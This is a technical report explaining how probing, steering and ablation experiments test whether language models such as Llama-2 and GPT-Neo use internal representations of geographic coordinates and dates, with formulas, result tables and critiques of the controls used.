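# Steering and ablation tests of space and time representations in language models

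## What is read from the activations, and what would show that the model uses it

Steering and ablation are ways of editing a language model's internal activity while it runs, to find out what that activity does. Steering adds something to the activity, ablation removes something from it, and the experimenter measures how the model's output changes. Researchers have applied both methods to many properties, including the language of a reply and the tendency to refuse a request. This report covers place and time, such as the latitude and longitude of a city, the year a person was born, and the date a song came out.

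Much of this work starts from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), which showed that a linear formula could recover coordinates in space and time from the activations of Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. Gurnee and Tegmark offered this as evidence in a dispute over whether a system trained on text alone learns a large collection of superficial statistics or something closer to a model of the world. The finding leaves open whether the model uses these coordinates, because a researcher may be able to read a latitude out of a model that makes no use of it.

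### The residual stream and the last token of a name

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-2 is a transformer, the standard design for such models, and consists of a stack of layers. The smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, has 32 layers. At every token position the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer performs a computation on this vector and adds the result to it. The vector has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

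Every layer adds to the same stream, so a change at one layer passes on to later layers. A downstream reader is any later layer, attention head or neuron that takes information from the edited vector.

In Llama-2, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "Lake of the Ozarks", the activations at "Lake" contain no information about "Ozarks", but those at the last token can contain information about the whole name. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore ran each name through the model and saved the residual stream at its last token at every layer. Earlier studies of how models recall facts also support this choice, since they found that early and middle layers tend to output facts about a subject at the last token of its name.

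### The linear probe and its scores

A linear probe is a linear regression that predicts a property from activations. For n names, the activations at one layer form a table A with n rows and one column per entry of the residual stream. The true values form a second table Y, with two columns for places (latitude and longitude) and one for dates. Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression, which picks the weights W as follows:

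Ŵ = argmin_W ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Without the penalty, thousands of free weights could fit the quirks of the training names. Each column of Ŵ is a weight vector w for one coordinate, and the probe's reading for an activation h is

ŷ = w·h + b

where b is a constant that accounts for the average. Seen as a direction in activation space, w is the probe direction.

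Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets of names. Three cover space, with places in the world, the United States and New York City. Three cover time, with historical figures by year of death (1000 BC to AD 2000), songs, films and books by release date (1950 to 2020), and *New York Times* headlines by publication date (2010 to 2020). They scored each probe on names outside its training set by R², the share of variance in the property that the probe predicts. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean. These are the scores of probes at 60% of each model's depth.

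| Dataset | Names | R², 7B | R², 13B | R², 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Probe scores are higher for larger models on every dataset. They are lowest for New York City, which Gurnee and Tegmark had expected because most of its schools, bridges and housing projects are obscure. Scores rise smoothly until about halfway through the layers, then level off. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, found the same pattern when he fitted a more flexible kind of probe to two of these datasets in the 7-billion-parameter model.

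A linear probe reads the information about as well as a nonlinear one. Replacing the linear probe with a neural network of 256 neurons raised the 7-billion-parameter model's world score from 0.881 to 0.897 but lowered its headline score from 0.564 to 0.467. Putting a question about the location before the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens there lowered the scores.

R² compares a probe with a guess at the mean, which is a low bar when names hint at location. A place whose name ends in "-ville" or "-grad" is more likely to be in some regions than others. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-ran one of the probes, getting an R² of 0.218 for New York City against the published 0.219, and then made a comparison with predictions from spelling alone. For world and US places, spelling accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw R². The Llama-2 probes recover 63–77% of what spelling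 leaves unexplained, so the activations do hold geographical information beyond the letters of the name. Static word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) also hold some, and reach an R² of about 0.5 for places in *World Properties without World Models* (2026). Newer and smaller models hold geographical information too. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports an R² of 0.62 for latitude and 0.66 for longitude on held-out cities in Qwen3-1.7B.

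### Why a good reading does not show use

Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that their probes' high accuracy on new names "does not imply that the model actually uses these representations". The experimenter supplies the true coordinates, and the regression fits a combination of several thousand activation values to them.

They gave an example of how this could mislead. Suppose the model has a separate feature for membership of each country and nothing else about location. A probe can add these features up, weighting each by the latitude of its country, and so place every city at the centre of its country. The result looks like a latitude, but the geometry comes from the regression and its labels, and the model itself holds only a list of countries. (When they left whole countries out of the training data, the probes did worse on those countries, though still better than chance.)

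A linear readout can partly recover coordinates even from an untrained network. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), such a readout recovers the coordinates of Manhattan street intersections from a trained transformer with an R² of 0.988. The same readout on a network with random weights still reaches 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude, though that network cannot have learned to use the coordinates. The trained network may well use them, but the paper states that the readout does not show this.

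The residual stream may also contain latitude as a by-product. A model that represents a city's country, climate and language will carry information from which latitude can be inferred, whether or not any later component uses latitude itself.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use causal inference to describe the gap between what a probe can read from activations and what the model uses. A probe shows that activations are associated with a property, but only an experiment that changes the activations can show whether the output depends on them. They annotated 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. This count concerns the wording of the claims, and they do not conclude that the findings themselves are unreliable.

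### Steering and ablation as formulas

Let h be the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Steering replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. If v is a probe direction, the strength has a natural unit, because the probe converts activations into degrees or years. Suppose the experimenter wants to change the reading by D. An edit δ changes the reading by w·δ, so it must satisfy w·δ = D. Many edits do. The smallest runs parallel to w, since any part of δ at right angles to w adds length without moving the reading:

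δ = D·w/|w|²

The edit adds D·w/|w|² to the activation h, so its length is |D|/|w|. Tokyo lies at latitude 35.7 and Buenos Aires at −34.6. To give Tokyo the latitude of Buenos Aires, D must be −34.6 − 35.7 = −70.3, and the edited activation is h − 70.3·w/|w|². If w had a length of 20, for example, the edit would have a length of about 3.5. The ridge penalty shrinks w, so a heavier penalty makes the edit larger for the same D. It is therefore useful to report the size of an edit relative to the size of h as well as in degrees.

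The calculation starts from Tokyo's true latitude. If the probe reads Tokyo as 33, the same edit takes the reading to −37.3. The edit changes the longitude reading only to the extent that the two probe directions overlap. If they are at right angles, the longitude stays at 139.7° E, and the edited coordinates fall east of Adelaide in South Australia, not in Buenos Aires. The smallest edit that moves both coordinates at once is W(WᵀW)⁻¹D, where the columns of W are the two weight vectors and D is the vector of the two changes.

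When an edit is designed to change a probe's reading, the new reading is not evidence that the model uses the representation. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, give a case where the probe's reading and the model's output did not match. They wrote documents that switch between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. From the middle layer of ten models, a decoder could tell how many sentences had passed since the last language switch with 84–96% accuracy (chance was 33.3%). They then shifted the activations from the average for one count towards the average for another. The decoder gave the intended count in 94.2% of cases, against 6.6% for a random shift of the same size.

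Shifting the language count from 1 to 2 had no consistent effect on the output compared with an equally large shift of the topic count. The difference between the two shifts in the model's preference for an English or a German continuation averaged −0.0046 and was positive in five of the ten models. But the preference did depend on the position in the schedule in all ten, so the models had the relevant information in some form. Only one of the possible shifts was tested on the output, at one layer, and other edits might have worked. A probe direction may also differ from the direction that later layers use. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), a probe separated two classes perfectly, but steering with its direction had a far weaker effect than steering with the difference between the two classes' average activations.

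Ablation of a direction subtracts the component of h along w:

h′ = h − (w·h/|w|²)·w

Afterwards w·h′ = 0, and the probe returns the constant b for every name. Many experimenters subtract only the departure from the average activation μ:

h′ = h − (w·(h − μ)/|w|²)·w

Every place then gets the average place's reading, and the edit does not push the activation to a value that never occurs in ordinary text. Ablating a single neuron means setting its activation to zero.

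The second formula is a steering edit in which D differs from name to name. If the average latitude in a dataset were 30, ablation would change the latitude read from the activations by −5.7 degrees for Tokyo and 64.6 degrees for Buenos Aires. A test that used only cities near the average latitude would find little effect even in a model that relies heavily on the direction.

Removing one direction may also leave some of the information behind. Zhang and Marin-Llobet removed the two-dimensional plane that held the language count and trained a new decoder on the remaining activations. Accuracy fell from 0.897 to 0.426, a loss of 84% of the signal above chance, so the new decoder still recovered 16% from elsewhere in the activations. If ablating a latitude direction changes no answers, the model may not use latitude, or it may get latitude from the information that remains.

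### What a convincing test has to show

In the Tokyo example, the latitude reading is moved by −70.3 degrees, and the prompt asks whether January is a summer or a winter month there. If the model uses the coordinate, "summer" should become more likely. An edit of half the size leaves the reading at about 0.5, close to the equator, and should have an intermediate effect. An edit of +70.3 degrees should not have the same effect as the original edit. If it does, the edits have probably disturbed the model in some general way rather than changed a latitude.

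A hard enough push in any direction can change what a model writes, so these tests need a matched random control, which makes the same edit, at the same size, along a random direction or on a random neuron. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steers OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In that paper, a random direction lowered the outcome measure by 6.58 percentage points at one strength and by 7.81 at double that strength. The probe's direction had a much larger effect. At the lower strength, it differed from the random direction by +23.70 points when added and −17.78 when subtracted. The paper calls a single random direction a limited control. With a few dozen, an experimenter can see how much the effects of random edits vary and where the real edit falls among them.

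A fair control for ablation subtracts a random vector as long as the one that the ablation removed. Subtracting the component of h along a random direction may remove much less, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions that component is typically only about 1/64 as long as h.

Even a clean pattern is hard to interpret without any control. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tests both removing and adding directions for moral categories in a version of OLMo. Removing a category's direction harmed that category more than the others, and adding it moved the text towards the category in proportion to the amount added. The experiments had no random-direction control, and the paper notes that these effects cannot be distinguished from the general effect of intervening.

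Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four chat models on seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, along the average difference between activations for contrasting answers. He compared each direction with a random vector of equal length, a direction built the same way from shuffled labels (to guard against effects of the procedure itself), and a direction that disturbed the model's unrelated output as much as the real one did. The real directions moved the behaviours substantially more than any of these controls did.

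The edit should also leave unrelated answers unchanged. After the edit to Tokyo's latitude, the model's answer for the month of summer should change, but its answer for the city's population should not. Raj measured accuracy on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and accepted a steering strength only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change stayed above a limit of −1, −3 or −5 percentage points. He then kept these settings fixed and tried them on new questions. At the 1-point limit, 37.5% of the nonzero settings still showed the intended effect and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5 points. Some settings that passed damaged abilities outside the three tests, so a short list of unrelated questions may miss harm that a longer list would find.

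Finally, the model must still write normally after the edit. An edit that reduces the output to nonsense will lower accuracy on latitudes along with everything else, and researchers running an ablation study could mistake this drop for evidence that the model uses its latitude representation. Checking the output is usually easy. When Modell steered the release years of songs, films and books, he recorded how often the model completed the sentence with any year.

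### What adding shows and what removing shows

Adding a direction and removing it test different things. If steering along the latitude direction changes the model's answer, this shows that the direction can affect the answer, at least on those prompts, but not that the model relies on it when nobody intervenes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) objects that the edit may bypass the computation that would normally produce the feature. Joshi and colleagues call a successful steering vector a control handle and distinguish this from the claim that the model has an internal variable for the concept.

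If removing the direction makes the answer worse and removing a matched control does not, the answer depends on that direction. This is closer to what people mean when they say that the model uses its representation of latitude. But if ablation has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction, because a second pathway may carry the same information. Ablation also shows dependence only for the prompts tested, since the model may need a direction to name the nearest ocean but not to name the capital.

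The same distinction applies to experiments that copy activations from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying from a clean prompt into a corrupted one finds activations sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction finds those necessary to maintain it. Testing for both requires copying in both directions.

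### Language choice as an example of current practice

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used steering and ablation, with controls, to test whether a single direction decides which language a model writes in. His main model was Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 entries. He collected activations for 20,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, split them into their main axes of variation, and kept the axis at each layer that best separated the languages. He then steered along and ablated that axis on 500 other sentence pairs and measured the share of Chinese characters in the output.

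With English prompts, the unedited model wrote no Chinese. Steering towards Chinese at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese to 0.994, while random directions of equal length raised it to 0.027. With Chinese prompts, the share started at 0.890. Steering away from Chinese at the same layer lowered it to 0.001, while random edits lowered it to 0.866. The experiment also included different steering strengths and a count of repeated phrases to detect breakdown. At layer 17, for example, steering gave a Chinese share of 0.949 with a repetition rate of 0.043.

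Ablating the axis at early or middle layers did not change the share of Chinese in the output. Ablating it at layer 24, the last, cut that share from 0.890 to 0.176, and the model reverted to English. Adding the axis at layer 18 is enough to switch the language, but there is no sign that the model depends on it there. Srivastav suggests that several directions redundantly represent the language, which would explain why adding one has a large effect and removing it has little.

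Srivastav reports random controls for steering but none for ablation, which weakens the result at layer 24. He also finds that steering at the last layer tends to make the text collapse into repetition. In his other model, Llama-3.2-1B, random edits to the late layers caused some drift in language. Ablation worked at the last layer of that model too, cutting the Chinese share from 0.934 to 0.26. Random ablations of equal size at those layers would show whether the drop comes from losing the language axis or from the fragility of the layer.

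## Pinning and removing single space and time neurons in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark edited single neurons in Llama-2 to find out whether the model uses its information about place and time. A neuron is a small computing unit inside a layer, and Llama-2-7B has 11,008 in each of its 32 layers. They looked for neurons that individually do roughly what a probe does, changed the activity of a few, and recorded the effect on the model's predictions.

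### Neurons whose weights point along the probe direction

A neuron takes information from the residual stream through its input weights and adds its result back through its output weights. Both sets of weights are vectors with as many entries as the stream, so an experimenter can compare them with a probe direction. In Llama-2 each neuron has two input vectors, g and r. Leaving out a rescaling step, its activation for a residual stream h is

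a = SiLU(g·h) × (r·h)

and the neuron adds a·o to the stream, where o is its output vector. SiLU is a function that returns almost zero for strongly negative numbers and leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, so g acts as a gate on whatever r picks up.

Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose input or output weights had a high cosine similarity with the probe direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A neuron with aligned input weights is downstream of the direction and reads from it. A neuron with aligned output weights adds to the direction, but later components may or may not use that information.

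Gurnee and Tegmark then used the weights of the best-matching neurons as probes, projecting the activations for each name onto them. The results tracked the true location or date for every type of name in a dataset, such as cities as well as natural landmarks. One time neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model, L19.3610 (neuron 3610 in layer 19), had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The square of 0.77 is 0.59, compared with an R² of 0.788 for the full probe on the same dataset. This comparison is rough because they plot rank correlations for these neurons.

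"Language Models Represent Space and Time" describes the probe as an approximate upper bound on how well the model represents a date or coordinate, since the regression is trained on the true answers. A single neuron gives a lower bound. Many researchers think that models spread most features over many neurons (superposition), so one neuron will usually capture only part of what the model represents.

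The neuron is better evidence than the probe in one respect. The regression might have built its latitude out of country features, but the neuron's weights come from training on text, with no coordinates or dates as labels. Gurnee and Tegmark used labels only to choose which neurons to look at, so if a neuron orders places by latitude, that order did not come from the regression. But the neuron may respond to something that correlates with latitude, such as a tropical climate, and even if it sets a lower bound on what the model represents, it doesn't show that the model uses that representation.

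### How the claim of use changed

The first version of the paper, from October 2023, had no interventions, but it called the neurons "very strong evidence that the model has learned and makes use of" features for space and time. Gurnee and Tegmark also reported that their models had trouble with basic questions about spatial and temporal relations without multi-step reasoning. They named causal experiments as the natural next step, but this difficulty complicated such experiments.

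In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that finding something in a model that correlates with space does not show that the model represents space. He also quoted the computer scientist Ernie Davis, who proposed a test of whether the model uses the positions mapped from it. The original paper's map put a fair number of North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. Davis suggested asking the model for the distance from one of these cities to a correctly placed one, and checking whether the answer matched the wrong position. He was willing to bet at very long odds that it would not.

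A positive result would be strong evidence, because a model would otherwise be unlikely to make exactly the distance errors that a misplaced city predicts. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the probe may have misplaced a city that the model represents well, or the model may have memorised the distance from text.

Gurnee and Tegmark added an appendix of neuron interventions in the second version of their paper, before the final text that they presented as a poster at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. They also made their claims more cautious, though they kept the sentence about very strong evidence. In the first abstract they wrote of "literal world models", and in the second they wrote that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". In the discussion, they "conjecture, but do not show" that there is a causal world model behind these ingredients.

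### Pinning one time neuron

The first intervention fixes, or pins, the activation of L19.3610 at a chosen value. In the notation above, pinning a neuron at the value c changes the stream to

h′ = h + (c − a)·o

Pinning a neuron's activation at c is a steering edit along the neuron's output vector with strength c − a, where a is its normal activation. The strength varies between tokens because a does.

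Gurnee and Tegmark carried out the test as follows:

- They took one famous song, one film and one book, and wrote a prompt for each that gave the title and creator and ended "was written in 19".
- They pinned L19.3610 at a range of values on all tokens of the prompt.
- At each value they recorded the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens.
- They did the same for nine other neurons in the layer, L19.0 to L19.8.

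Llama-2 splits numbers into single digits, so the token after "19" gives the decade. A "7" places the work in the 1970s.

Changing the activation of L19.3610 could change the predicted token for all three works. The neuron's weights track release dates, and this result shows that its output can also causally affect the decade the model predicts. This is a notable effect for one neuron among more than 350,000.

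The control group is small. Neuron numbers are arbitrary, so the first nine in the layer are as good as a random sample, but a neuron would beat all nine by chance one time in ten. The edits may also differ in size. The length of an edit is |c − a| times the length of o, so pinning two neurons at the same value can change the residual stream by quite different amounts. Gurnee and Tegmark plot the comparison as curves but give no number for the difference.

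The paper's text also claims only that the predicted digit can change. This does not establish the most convincing pattern, in which the decade gets steadily later as the activation rises or steadily earlier as it falls. The three works are too few to show how often either would happen.

Pinning the neuron on every token also leaves it unclear how the neuron affects the answer. If the model looks up a release date at the last token of the title and later layers carry it forward, then pinning the neuron at that token alone should change the answer. The neuron might instead act at the final token, "19", by making some digits more likely than others. It would then affect the decade without changing what the model represents about the song. Pinning the neuron only at the title's last token in one run and only at "19" in another would distinguish these cases.

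### Setting four neurons to zero

The ablation test covers two space neurons and two time neurons from layers 18 to 20 of Llama-2-7B, just past the middle of the model, where the probe scores level off. Gurnee and Tegmark first ran the model on selected Wikipedia text, including articles on places and on contemporary art and entertainment. They recorded the loss at each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Then they set one neuron to zero, ran the text again, and listed the ten contexts in which the loss rose most.

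When loss is measured with natural logarithms, as is standard, a rise of x divides the probability of the correct token by eˣ. A rise of 2.107 therefore cuts that probability to about an eighth of its previous value.

| Neuron | Type | Largest rise | Tenth-largest rise | Correct tokens in the ten contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L20.7573 | Space | 2.107 | 1.762 | Seven climate codes, two temperatures, one month |
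| L20.7423 | Space | 1.971 | 1.072 | Five "Europe", one "Western", one "Southern", two year digits, one other |
| L18.9387 | Time | 2.254 | 1.253 | Nine from album or song titles, one other |
| L19.3610 | Time | 1.082 | 0.805 | Six from album or song titles, two year digits, two other |

The lists have clear themes. For L20.7573, most of the contexts end where an article gives a code from the Köppen climate classification, and all seven codes are Aw (tropical savanna) or Am (tropical monsoon). For L20.7423, the model became less able to predict "Europe" in sentences about Mount Etna, Mount Elbrus and one of the continent's oldest cities. For L18.9387, the tokens whose predictions worsened most are mostly the first words of album titles, in sentences about singles from the early 1990s.

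None of these results requires the neurons to encode a coordinate or a year. In six of the seven climate contexts, the word "tropical" appears shortly before the code, so a neuron that links tropical climates to their codes would produce the same list. Such a neuron would also correlate with latitude, since tropical places lie near the equator. L20.7423 could likewise represent whether a place belongs to Europe. One of its contexts is about Tenerife, a Spanish island off the coast of Africa, and the correct token there is "Europe". Album titles are tied even less closely to dates than these tokens are to coordinates. The fact that a song came out in 1992 may help a model recall which album it came from, but so may the singer or the style of music.

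The digits of years test the neurons' labels more directly, and the results only partly fit those labels. Zeroing the time neuron L19.3610 raised the loss by 0.912 on the decade in which the original run of *Carry On* films ended and by 0.866 on the last digit of 2018. But the largest rise for a year digit in any of the four lists, 1.631, came from zeroing the space neuron L20.7423, in a sentence about a Portuguese goalkeeper's tournament in 1984. This would make sense if the neuron helps the model recognise European competitions, but it also shows that a neuron selected for space can matter more to a particular date than one selected for time.

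### What the lists can and cannot establish

Any neuron has ten contexts where removing it raises the loss most, and a long text contains many chances for a large rise. Since neurons often respond to particular kinds of text, these contexts might share a theme even for a randomly chosen neuron. Gurnee and Tegmark do not report such lists for control neurons or the average change in loss, so the tables cannot show whether removing a space neuron harms predictions about places in general, or harms them more than other predictions.

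The tenth-largest rise in loss for L19.3610 is 0.805, so in every context outside its list, removing the neuron cut the probability of the correct token by a factor of 2.2 at most. For the two year digits in the list, the probability fell by factors of about 2.5 and 2.4. A selection of Wikipedia articles on art and entertainment will contain many release dates, and none of their digits had a larger drop than these. The model can therefore largely do without this neuron, even though pinning it can change a decade. Superposition would predict this, as other neurons would carry much of the same information. The bound is less informative for dates that the model could not have predicted even with the neuron intact.

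*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) describes an ablation test with better controls. The experiment ablated 5,228 neurons linked to grammatical categories, about 1.1% of the neurons in its model, using 200 test samples for each category. It then repeated the ablation with an equal number of randomly selected neurons in each layer.

For the Llama-2 neurons, the same design would compare each space or time neuron with many random neurons from its own layer and average the results over all predictions about places or dates, as well as over unrelated text.

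### Later work on neurons for place and time

No published study appears to have repeated these tests on the four Llama-2 neurons. The closest later finding is in *The Other Mind* (2025), which reports neurons that respond preferentially to temporal content in ten open models. For each year from 1525 to 2524, it averages the activations of the 1,000 neurons with the strongest preference. In several models the average is lowest at one year and rises on either side in a roughly logarithmic curve, which is sharper in larger models. In one layer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a logarithmic curve fitted the activations for past years with an R² of 0.756.

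These are patterns in activations, so, like the probe results, they do not show whether the model uses the information. They also suggest that pinning a neuron to a value may not pick out a single date. If the neuron's activation is lowest at one year, the same higher value occurs once before that year and once after it.

Ablating neurons had little effect in a different spatial task. *From Text to Space* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on navigating a small grid described in text, and identified 286 neurons whose activity tracked whether a move was correct. These neurons were also more active on general questions about space than on other questions. With all 286 silenced, the model still succeeded in 55% of trials on a five-by-five grid, compared with 59% when intact. The paper concludes that spatial information is widely distributed through the model. Grid position differs from geography, but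 the result clearly shows that neurons can correlate with a spatial property even when the model barely depends on them.

Testing neurons one at a time can also miss those that matter only together. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its method, which picks 12 candidate neurons largely by their individual effects. If a dozen time neurons compensate for one another, zeroing any one of them may have little effect even when zeroing all of them has a large effect. The paper also lists as a weakness that it uses one random control group per question rather than a distribution of such groups.

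### Why a neuron edit does not test the probe direction

Pinning or zeroing a neuron moves the stream along the neuron's output vector o, which is only partly aligned with the probe direction w. The probe's reading changes by

(c − a)(w·o) = (c − a)·|w|·|o|·cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Suppose that the cosine is 0.3, which would be far above chance in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Only 9% of the squared length of the edit then lies along the probe direction, and the other 91% lies at right angles to it. Any effect on a decade or a climate code could come from that larger part.

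A direct test would add or remove the latitude or longitude direction and measure the effect on the model's answers to questions about places. Gurnee and Tegmark did not add or remove either direction, and apart from the nine control neurons, they pinned only a time neuron. *More than Correlation* (2023) tested spatial representations by editing the representations of cities in two smaller models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2, and measuring how well the models then predicted each city's country.

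## Moving a city's coordinates in GPT-Neo and DeBERTa

Yida Chen and four colleagues at Harvard published *More than Correlation* in December 2023, two months after the first version of Gurnee and Tegmark's paper. Chen's team makes its edits using a probe trained to predict each city's coordinates.

Chen and colleagues used two models, both much smaller than Llama-2. GPT-Neo, an open model modeled on GPT-3, has 1.3 billion parameters and predicts the next token from the ones before it. DeBERTa-v2 has 1.5 billion and learned by filling in missing words, so it can use the words on both sides of a gap. The team took cities from a public dataset, keeping only the 100 countries with the most entries. Because many cities share a name, they added each city's administrative district, as in "London, Ontario".

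### A probe that measures its error on a globe

Chen and colleagues put each city's name into the prompt "The latitude and longitude of ... is" and averaged the activations over all tokens, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had used only the last token of the name. As a first check, Chen and colleagues compared the distances between countries in GPT-Neo's activations with the real distances. The average rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.21, and they describe these findings as neither highly robust nor conclusive.

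The probes gave clearer results. The error of the linear probe on DeBERTa's activations stopped falling at around layer 12, and the maps drawn from GPT-Neo's activations followed a similar trend. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, consistently predicted the coordinates better than linear probes, especially in GPT-Neo. Gurnee and Tegmark had found little or no gain from a nonlinear probe in Llama-2.

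Probes for coordinates usually learn by minimising the squared error in degrees, which treats the Earth as a flat map. Two points on the equator at 179° E and 179° W are 2 degrees apart, but squared error counts them as 358 degrees apart. A degree of longitude also covers about 111 km at the equator and only about 56 km at 60° north. The alternative that Chen and colleagues propose, GeoDist, is the great-circle distance, which is the shortest route over the Earth's surface. For two points with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ and longitudes ψ₁ and ψ₂, it is

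d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²((φ₁ − φ₂)/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²((ψ₁ − ψ₂)/2) )

where r is the Earth's radius. The two cosines shrink the longitude term towards the poles, and the squared sine gives the same value for 2 degrees as for 358. For Tokyo and Buenos Aires the formula gives about 18,400 km, close to the maximum of about 20,000 km for any two places on Earth. On the maps that GeoDist probes drew from GPT-Neo's activations, the cities of each country formed separate groups. With squared error, the cities of China and Japan were mixed together.

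### Following the probe's gradient

To edit a city, Chen and colleagues used the gradient of the probe's loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each entry of the activation changes. A step against the gradient lowers the loss:

h₍t+1₎ = h₍t₎ − ∂L(f(h₍t₎), y)/∂h₍t₎

Here h₍t₎ is the activation after t steps, f is the probe, y holds the target coordinates and L is either squared error or GeoDist. The model's and probe's weights stay fixed. If y is the city's true location, the steps move the probe's prediction towards it (gradient descent). Replacing the minus sign with a plus moves the prediction away from it (gradient ascent). If y is another city's location, gradient descent moves the prediction towards that city.

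For a linear probe of one coordinate with squared error, the rule reduces to steering. Let e be the error of the reading, w·h + b − y. The gradient is then 2e·w, so every step runs along the probe direction, and the error changes as follows:

- descent: e₍t+1₎ = (1 − 2|w|²) · e₍t₎
- ascent: e₍t+1₎ = (1 + 2|w|²) · e₍t₎

As long as |w| is less than 1, descent shrinks the error towards zero. The total edit approaches a length of |e₀|/|w|, where e₀ is the starting error, and this is the smallest edit that corrects the reading. Ascent increases the error without limit. If 2|w|² were 0.05, for example, 80 steps of descent would cut an error of 10 degrees to about 0.2 degrees. 80 steps of ascent would raise it to almost 500 degrees, which would put the reading outside the range of possible latitudes and longitudes, and the edit would be about 49 times as long as the descent edit.

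With GeoDist the error does not grow in this way, because it cannot exceed half of the Earth's circumference, and a neural-network probe has no equally simple formula. But the update rule does not limit the length of the edit in either case.

### A country classifier on the last layer

In the first test, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a city's country from the model's last-layer activations. They edited the city's activations at an earlier layer, ran the remaining layers, and gave the resulting last-layer activations to the classifier. In GPT-Neo, the classifier's accuracy rose steadily as descent moved the reading towards the true location. Ascent lowered the accuracy, and random noise did not change it. Descent also raised the classifier's logit for the correct country (its score before conversion to a probability) by 0.122 on average.

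The experimenters trained the classifier on labelled cities, as they had trained the probe, so its output is not the model's own answer. Much of an edit at a middle layer can remain in the residual stream at the last layer, where a classifier that has learned to recognize Japanese cities can detect it, even if none of the layers in between used the coordinates.

The edit also supplies the answer, because gradient descent writes the city's true coordinates into the activations, and those coordinates nearly determine its country. The rise in accuracy therefore shows that location information inserted in the middle of the model is still present at the end in a form that a trained classifier can use.

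The random noise is a weak control. Only about 1/45 of a random vector's length typically lies along any given direction in GPT-Neo's 2,048 dimensions, so the noise would hardly affect the classifier unless it were very large. Chen and colleagues do not report whether it was as large as the gradient edits.

For DeBERTa, editing with the GeoDist loss raised the classifier's accuracy by 0.025 more than editing with squared error. For GPT-Neo, the two losses gave similar gains, though GeoDist's were larger for small edits. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models represent the Earth's real geometry. A simpler reading is that GeoDist trains a better probe, which makes the edit more accurate.

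The classifier test is more informative when the target is a different city. Chen and colleagues pushed GPT-Neo's activations for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The logits for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell. This is the pattern to expect if location feeds into the classifier's decision, and general damage would be unlikely to produce it. But the change was too small to alter the prediction, which remained Japan. (Gurnee and Tegmark's example of a model that stores only country membership would also explain an unflipped answer.)

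The map of these changes shows losses on the right, including Asia, and gains on the left, including South America. Editing longitude alone might produce the same pattern. Comparing Argentina with Canada's Atlantic provinces, which lie at similar longitudes but north of the equator, would show whether the latitude edit had any effect.

*World Modeling in Transformers* reports a similar test in which the answer did flip, and the model itself gave the answer. The model was trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The test used two intersections that are each one move from the same goal but need different moves to reach it. With the taxi at one of them, the edit subtracted that intersection's feature from the activations and added the other's. In 93.0% of 200 scenes, the model then chose the correct move for the other intersection, compared with 0.0% without an edit and 8.0% with the features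 of random intersections.

Editing along probe directions in the same model succeeded in at most 59.0% of cases. Gradient edits depend on a probe too, so a small effect in GPT-Neo may partly reflect a poor choice of direction. The two cases also differ because the taxi model needs its position at every move, while a general language model rarely needs a city's coordinates.

### The model's own next word

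The second test used GPT-Neo's own predictions. Each prompt contained a city and its district, followed by "is located in the country of", and Chen and colleagues checked whether the model's next token matched the correct country. If a country's name had several tokens, they checked only the first. They edited the activation at the last token of the city's name at layer 12, taking 80 steps of descent in one run and 80 steps of ascent in another.

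| Change after 80 steps | Towards the true location | Away from the true location |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.0018 | −0.4959 |
| Top-5 accuracy (correct token among the five most likely) | +0.0035 | −0.6984 |
| Average logit of the correct country | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

A caption in the paper assigns some of these numbers to the wrong edit. For example, it lists the drop of 0.4959 under descent, but the text is clear that both accuracy measures rose slightly under descent and fell to nearly zero under ascent.

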